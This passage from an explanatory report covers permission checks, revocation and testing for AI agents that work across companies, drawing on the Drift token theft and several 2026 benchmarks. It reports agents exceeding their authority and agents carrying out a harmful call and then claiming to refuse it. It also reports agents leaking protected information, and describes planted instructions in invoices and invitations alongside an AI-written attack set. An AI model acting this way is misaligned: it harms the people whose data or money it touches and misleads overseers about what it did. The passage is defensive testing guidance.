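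| The agent has copied ledger data into its memory or a file | Prevents further reads | Delete the copies, or block their use and release |
| Birch has received ledger data | Nothing | Ask Birch to delete it, which Alder cannot enforce |

Alder can find this work only if it keeps a record that links each queued call, sub-agent and copy to the permission it relies on. A list of Maya's active sign-ins would miss most of this work.

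### Salesloft Drift: tokens in another company's hands

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, said an intruder accessed its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

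*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens as genuine, so the intruder did not have to trick the chatbot or break into any customer's own systems.

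The web infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own breach. The intruder first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days studying the records, and on 17 August copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until 23 August.

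By then, revoking Drift's tokens could not recover the data. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. These were separate credentials, so revoking Drift's tokens had not disabled them. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

The first revocation also left other connections open. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, and Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

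Alder should therefore list the tokens that other companies hold for its systems and record what each one permits and how to revoke it. A chatbot that passes on visitors' questions may need to create support cases, but it is unlikely to need to export all of them. Cloudflare also recommends watching for large exports and restricting such connections by network address, which can make a stolen token useless elsewhere.

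### How many calls get through after withdrawal

A short token lifetime limits how long a withdrawn permission keeps working. Suppose Alder's ledger validates tokens by their signature and expiry time, without asking the sign-in service whether they are still good. Maya's agent receives a 60-minute token and makes 200 calls an hour. Alder withdraws access after ten minutes:

```
remaining lifetime      = 60 − 10 = 50 minutes
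calls after withdrawal  = 200 × 50/60 ≈ 167
```

The agent makes about 33 calls while it has permission and 167 after losing it. In the worst case, the sign-in service takes time to learn of the withdrawal and issues a new token just before it finds out. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) suggest budgeting for *v* × (TTL + δ) calls after the withdrawal, where *v* is the rate of calls, TTL is the token's lifetime and δ is the time the service takes to learn of the withdrawal.

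| Arrangement | Longest access after withdrawal | Calls at 200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, and the sign-in service learns after 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 217 |
| 60-minute tokens, and the sign-in service learns at once | 60 minutes | 200 |
| 5-minute tokens, and the sign-in service learns at once | 5 minutes | 17 |
| 60-minute tokens, and the ledger itself learns within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 |
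| The ledger asks the sign-in service about every call | None for new calls | 0 |

Five-minute tokens require 12 times as many token requests as one-hour tokens, and an outage at the sign-in service stops the agent within minutes. Checking every call with the sign-in service cuts off withdrawn permission fastest but makes every call depend on that service. Alder could use five-minute tokens for reading the ledger and check each payment with the sign-in service.

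Short access token lifetimes would have done little for Cloudflare, because the copying took less than five minutes and the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens. Unless a company revokes the refresh tokens too, a thief can use them to replace each access token when it expires.

### Sending revocations to other organisations

Birch's server cannot detect that Alder has withdrawn Maya's access unless Alder notifies it or the token expires. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that organisations should share revocations in real time, and cites the three days between Salesloft's revocation and the notice to Cloudflare. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and so has a commercial interest in this recommendation.

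A faster signal would have let Cloudflare start replacing its 104 tokens three days earlier, but it would not have stopped the copying, which had finished before Salesloft revoked anything. The email connection is a stronger argument for faster signals, because a quick warning about every token in Drift could have led other services to revoke theirs sooner.

Alder's signal to Birch would need to identify the issuer, the person or agent concerned, the permission withdrawn and the time. Birch should accept it only with a valid signature from Alder and apply it only to authority that came from Alder. Otherwise Rowan could lock out Alder's agents with a false message. Messages can get lost, so Birch still needs tokens that expire.

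### Revoking one delegation in a graph

A signal has to specify whose authority has ended, which is difficult when several people's agents share a helper. Suppose Alder's auditor also has an agent, and both agents use the records agent, which in turn calls Birch's agent:

```
Maya    → Maya's agent → Records agent
Auditor → Audit agent  → Records agent → Birch's agent
```

Alder now ends the delegation from Maya's agent to the records agent. A system that stops the records agent and everything below it would also interrupt the audit. Liu and colleagues call this *over-revocation*. The opposite fault, *under-revocation*, occurs if both delegations end but Alder stops only the agents on its own list, so Birch's agent keeps working.

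Their system, VERA, removes the withdrawn delegation from the graph and finds who has lost every path back to a source of authority:

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

G is the graph, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents that an unbroken chain connects to a trusted starting point, here Maya or the auditor. The backslash means "except for". If only Maya's delegation is withdrawn, T is empty, because the auditor's chain still reaches both the records agent and Birch's agent.

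If both delegations end together, the system must remove both before it calculates which agents lose permission. If it calculates the effect of each removal separately, the other chain is still in place each time, so combining the results revokes nobody. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Such misses could easily matter in an emergency, when administrators withdraw many permissions at once.

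Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one organisation's list did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time because its own rule defined the right answer. The researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages do not measure how often companies would encounter these faults.

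VERA's rule suits a shared agent that needs only one valid source of authority, but it is too permissive for work done on a particular person's behalf. After Maya's delegation ends, the records agent may continue the audit, but it must not use the auditor's permissions to finish Maya's search. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to one path needs a different rule. Alder can use the graph rule to decide which agents keep running and still reject every token for the withdrawn job that names Maya as its subject.

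VERA has each organisation sign both the delegations it makes and a list of the delegations its agents have accepted, so Birch can check a revocation without consulting a central service. Birch can then detect a forged revocation or a missing delegation. But VERA does not deliver the revocations, so Birch's agent keeps its access until the revocation arrives or its token expires.

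## Testing whether the permission system works

Suppose Alder and Birch have built their checks, and a manager at Alder has to decide whether Maya's agent may start work. A demonstration in which the agent resolves one invoice is weak evidence that the checks work, because it involves a known user, working services and no attacker. The tester also has to create harder cases, such as an unknown user, a failed service or an attacker.

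### A test matrix for Maya's task

The matrix covers one call, a request to read invoice B-2087 through Birch's invoice tool. Each row is a caller, and each column is a fault that the tester introduces into Birch's account lookup. Birch may reuse a lookup result for five minutes. In the last column, its cache holds an older result. Using that result would wrongly allow the read, except in Maya's row, where the result has only expired. Birch does not create accounts automatically in this example.

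| Caller | No fault | Timeout | Malformed answer | Stale cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Maya, linked to C-3318 | Allow | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Look her up again, then allow |
| Unknown: a colleague with no Birch account | Refuse, offer to link an account | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Ignore Maya's cached result, then refuse |
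| Ambiguous: Maya, linked to two accounts | Refuse, ask her to sign in to the right one | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Ignore the single match from before the second link, then refuse |
| Deleted: a former employee | Refuse | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Ignore the match from before the deletion, then refuse |
| Wrong tenant: a Rowan employee with Maya's subject number | Refuse, as if the invoice did not exist | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Refuse, log as unevaluated | Ignore the result for Alder's user, then refuse |

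Only two of the 20 cells end in "allow", so a system that refused everything would make the right decision in the other 18. The tester therefore has to check the logged reasons too and run Maya's row with many ordinary requests. The tester also needs a separate test to confirm that a call refused at the time limit does not run if the lookup returns C-3318 just afterward.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, ran tests similar to those in the "no fault" column, simulating attacks between two organisations with five agent models. Without checks, 54% of attempts with an expired certificate still failed because the model happened to refuse, as did 75% of attempts in which an issuer vouched for an organisation it did not own. With the checks on, every attempt of both kinds failed.

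A permission system that never checks expiry dates could pass half of its expiry tests if a model refuses those calls before they reach the system. To avoid this, Alder should send the test calls from a script instead of through a model.

Across all 14 attacks, the share that Nguyen and Husain's system contained rose from 43% to 84%. The simulation ran in a single process and did not cover availability under load, so it offers little evidence about the other columns of the matrix.

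### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | Forbidden calls that took effect ÷ forbidden calls attempted | The agent may announce a refusal after the call has run |
| Good calls refused | Permitted calls refused ÷ permitted calls attempted | One early refusal can ruin a whole task |
| Calls left unevaluated | Calls without a verdict ÷ all calls | Leaving them out hides outages |
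| Delay | Median time per check, and the time that 99% of checks stay under | An average hides the slow checks that cause timeouts |
| Prompts per task | Requests for approval ÷ tasks | A low figure may mean that the system fails to ask when it should |

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) frequently observed the risk in the first row in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, where agents carried out a harmful call and then refused it. The tester should therefore check the ledger and Birch's records for changes, whatever the agent says in its reply.

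Agents also make forbidden calls when there is no attacker. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the setup. Everyday pressures led to this more often than planted instructions did. Alder's tests should include normal working situations, such as a payment deadline that makes it tempting to settle with Birch early.

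Surapani and colleagues observe that studies almost always omit how often the system refuses good calls. They want testers to report this rate next to the attack results, with both taken from the same realistic workflows. Otherwise a supplier can improve one figure by making the other worse, as LeanGuard's read-only tests showed.

The delay from a permission check depends heavily on what the check does. Nguyen and Husain's checks added about 174 microseconds per request, or 7 milliseconds over a task with 40 calls. Surapani and colleagues expect a check that also considers the task's scope and the source of each argument to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per check, the same task would take eight seconds longer.

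### Counting what the agent could have done

All five measures depend on what happens during the test. Zhou and Zhang argue that testers should also count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, because an agent with excessive access may not use it during a normal run.

Suppose Birch has sent Alder 120 invoices. Alder's policy lets its agent read only B-2087, but the agent's token permits reading any of them. In 100 test runs the agent opens only B-2087, so the count of forbidden calls executed is zero. The tester then uses the same token in a script that requests all 120 invoices, and Birch returns every one. A planted instruction could therefore still get the agent to read the 119 invoices that the policy forbids.

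The script should run on a test copy of the data and work through a list, prepared in advance, of operations and records to try. Testers should judge permission failures by what they expose as well as by how many there are, because one way to reach suppliers' bank details matters more than access to 119 old invoices.

Zhou and Zhang also suggest that testers introduce events that rarely occur in a successful run, such as a permission being withdrawn halfway through or two agents competing for the same allowance. They suggest judging each run by its effects, not by whether it matches one expected sequence of calls. For example, Maya's agent might query Birch before or after it reads the delivery record, and either order could be acceptable.

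Surapani and colleagues offer a pre-deployment checklist, which the supplier must answer with evidence such as a policy, a log extract or a test result. They believe most deployments would fail on two points: whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions, and whether two permitted tools could together reveal more than the task requires.

### Three benchmarks of 2026

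Published benchmarks can save Alder some of this work, but none covers the whole of Maya's task.

*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep information within the right community. Each agent represents a user who may belong to several communities, such as a workplace and a health support group, and the agent keeps its memory and files as it moves between them. The benchmark has 208 scenarios. In 112, the communities stay fixed. In the other 96, they change first, for example because a member leaves or two communities merge.

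The researchers tested 13 combinations of a model and the software around it. The agents disclosed protected information in 29% to 96% of trials, depending on the combination, yet 12 of the 13 completed more than 85% of the legitimate tasks. Of 795 classified failures after a change, 29.9% came from agents continuing earlier work under the old rules, and 19.4% from agents still using a permission that had ended.

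CoSec deliberately leaves protected information within the agent's reach and tests whether the agent withholds it. An instruction to respect the boundaries reduced disclosure from 83% to 59% in one agent program but left it at 96% in another that used the same model. These results are a strong argument for a check outside the agent, although CoSec did not test such a check.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests checks that run before each tool call. Its 580 scenarios cover six fields, including email and finance, and use simulated tool replies. Three checks that run on a language model look for invalid arguments, skipped steps and irrelevant calls. If a call fails a check, the agent receives advice and can try again twice before the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

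With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks corrected 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed and caused failures in two of the 429 it had passed. The benchmark's failures involve incorrect tool use, such as creating a calendar event without first looking for conflicts. None of its failure types concerns authority, so a well-formed query for a record that Maya has no right to see could pass. The researchers also excluded scenarios with several equally valid solutions, the kind Zhou and Zhang want benchmarks to accommodate.

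DTap, the source of LeanGuard's workplace tests, is much larger. It simulates more than 50 systems, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 fields. Its 6,682 tasks consist of 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,998 indirect attacks and 1,878 direct ones. After each attack, a program inspects the simulated system to check whether the harm occurred, for instance whether a payment went through.

Chen, Liu and colleagues used an AI agent to write the attacks. This agent had up to ten rounds to improve each attack against a substitute agent, and the researchers kept the successful attacks to try on other agents. Indirect attacks succeeded in 17.7% to 55.7% of cases and direct attacks in 26.9% to 59.6%, depending on the agent tested.

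| Benchmark | Closest part of Maya's task | Crossings it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| CoSec | Alder's prices reaching Birch in a message or file | Matching Maya to a Birch account, and any check outside the agent |
| GuardianAgentBench | A check on the agent's ledger query before it runs | Whose authority the query carries, and Birch's decision on arrival |
| DTap | A planted instruction in Birch's invoice | Matching accounts between companies, and a check that fails during a call |

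Benchmark results differ on how much the software around a model matters. In DTap, direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 58.8% of the time in one agent framework and 38.6% in another. CoSec also found large differences, but Naik and colleagues found gaps of only two or three points. Correct tool use may depend mostly on the model, and security may depend more on how the software handles memory and permissions. Alder should test the exact combination of model and software it plans to run.

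Surapani and colleagues sketch a test closer to Maya's task but have not run it. One company's agent asks another company's agent to verify an invoice. To pass, the second agent must prove its identity, and investigators must be able to trace its database query to a person at the first company. In the hostile version, the second agent tries to use the token it received to read the first company's records.

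### How much a clean result proves

Suppose Alder's tester makes 300 independent attempts at forbidden calls and none succeeds. The true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%
```

Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, except in small tests:

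| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a failure rate of 1%, about ten of every 1,000 forbidden attempts would get through. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Similar attacks may succeed or fail together, just as the two copies of one model that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested tended to fail the same tasks. If Alder's 300 trials were 30 rewordings each of ten attacks, and all the rewordings of an attack had the same outcome, the tester would effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

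An attacker chooses attempts deliberately. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past a classifier. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing it. Even at random, an attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Persistence made a large difference in DTap's results. Almost all the agents refused harmful goals stated plainly, but many of the improved attacks with the same goals succeeded.

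The 1% bound is therefore useful for accidents that resemble the test cases, but it does not limit what a determined attacker can achieve. To test against attackers, Alder needs testers who learn from each refusal and try again. For a fixed rule, such as a check on a token's expiry date, sending the same expired token 300 times adds little, so the tester should try dates just before and after the limit, a missing date and a malformed one.

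### What the record of a refused call must contain

Surapani and colleagues trace a refused call from the user's request to the final record, using their example of a calendar invitation with a planted instruction:

1. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. The system lets the agent read the calendar but not send anything.
2. The agent reads the invitations, and the system labels their text as untrusted.
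3. The agent tries to look up the user's salary. The enforcement point refuses, because the lookup is outside the grant and untrusted text prompted it.
4. The agent tries to email an outside address, and the enforcement point refuses again.
5. The enforcement point records the decision with the rule that applied and the sources that influenced the call. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the call once or narrow the agent's permissions.

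Neither refusal required the system to recognise the invitation as an attack. An investigator can also work out from the record why the agent attempted the call, which they could not do from a log entry such as "email denied".

When a call crosses between companies, each of them holds only part of this information. Suppose Birch refuses to let Maya's agent accept a credit note because she has not confirmed it. The two records should contain the following:

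| Item | Alder's record | Birch's record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared call number | The number Alder's gateway gave the call | The same number |
| Time | When the call left and the reply arrived | When the call arrived and Birch decided |
| Who asked | Maya, her agent and any agents in between | Issuer, tenant, subject, calling software, matched account and matching method |
| Authority | Maya's grant to the agent, and the token's identifier | The token's identifier, issuer, audience, scope and expiry |
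| Request | Operation, invoice number and a hash of the full request | The same, calculated from what arrived |
| Why the agent asked | Maya's instruction and the documents that influenced the call | Usually unknown |
| Decision | Refused by Birch, with reference R-70418 | Refused, with the rule, its version and the missing confirmation |
| Effect | No settlement recorded | Credit note unchanged |

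The companies can compare the hashes to confirm that they are discussing the same request without exchanging its contents. Neither record should contain the token, because anyone who could read the log might then use the token. Surapani and colleagues also recommend removing sensitive values from the logged inputs, since a complete log is a valuable target.

They suggest linking the records in a *hash chain*, in which each record includes a hash of the one before it. Deleting or altering a refusal then breaks the chain, which an auditor can detect. If the agent's systems can rewrite the whole log, they can also rebuild the chain, so Alder should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system.

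Some designs do not record refusals. Nguyen and Husain's signed log records only allowed actions, so an investigator could not use it to reconstruct a refused call. Surapani and colleagues found no documented system for matching records between organisations, so Alder and Birch would have to agree on the shared call number themselves.

To test the records, each company can give its log to an employee who did not take part in the trial. The two employees should be able to tell from only the logs and the shared call number who asked for what, which rule stopped the call and whether anything changed.
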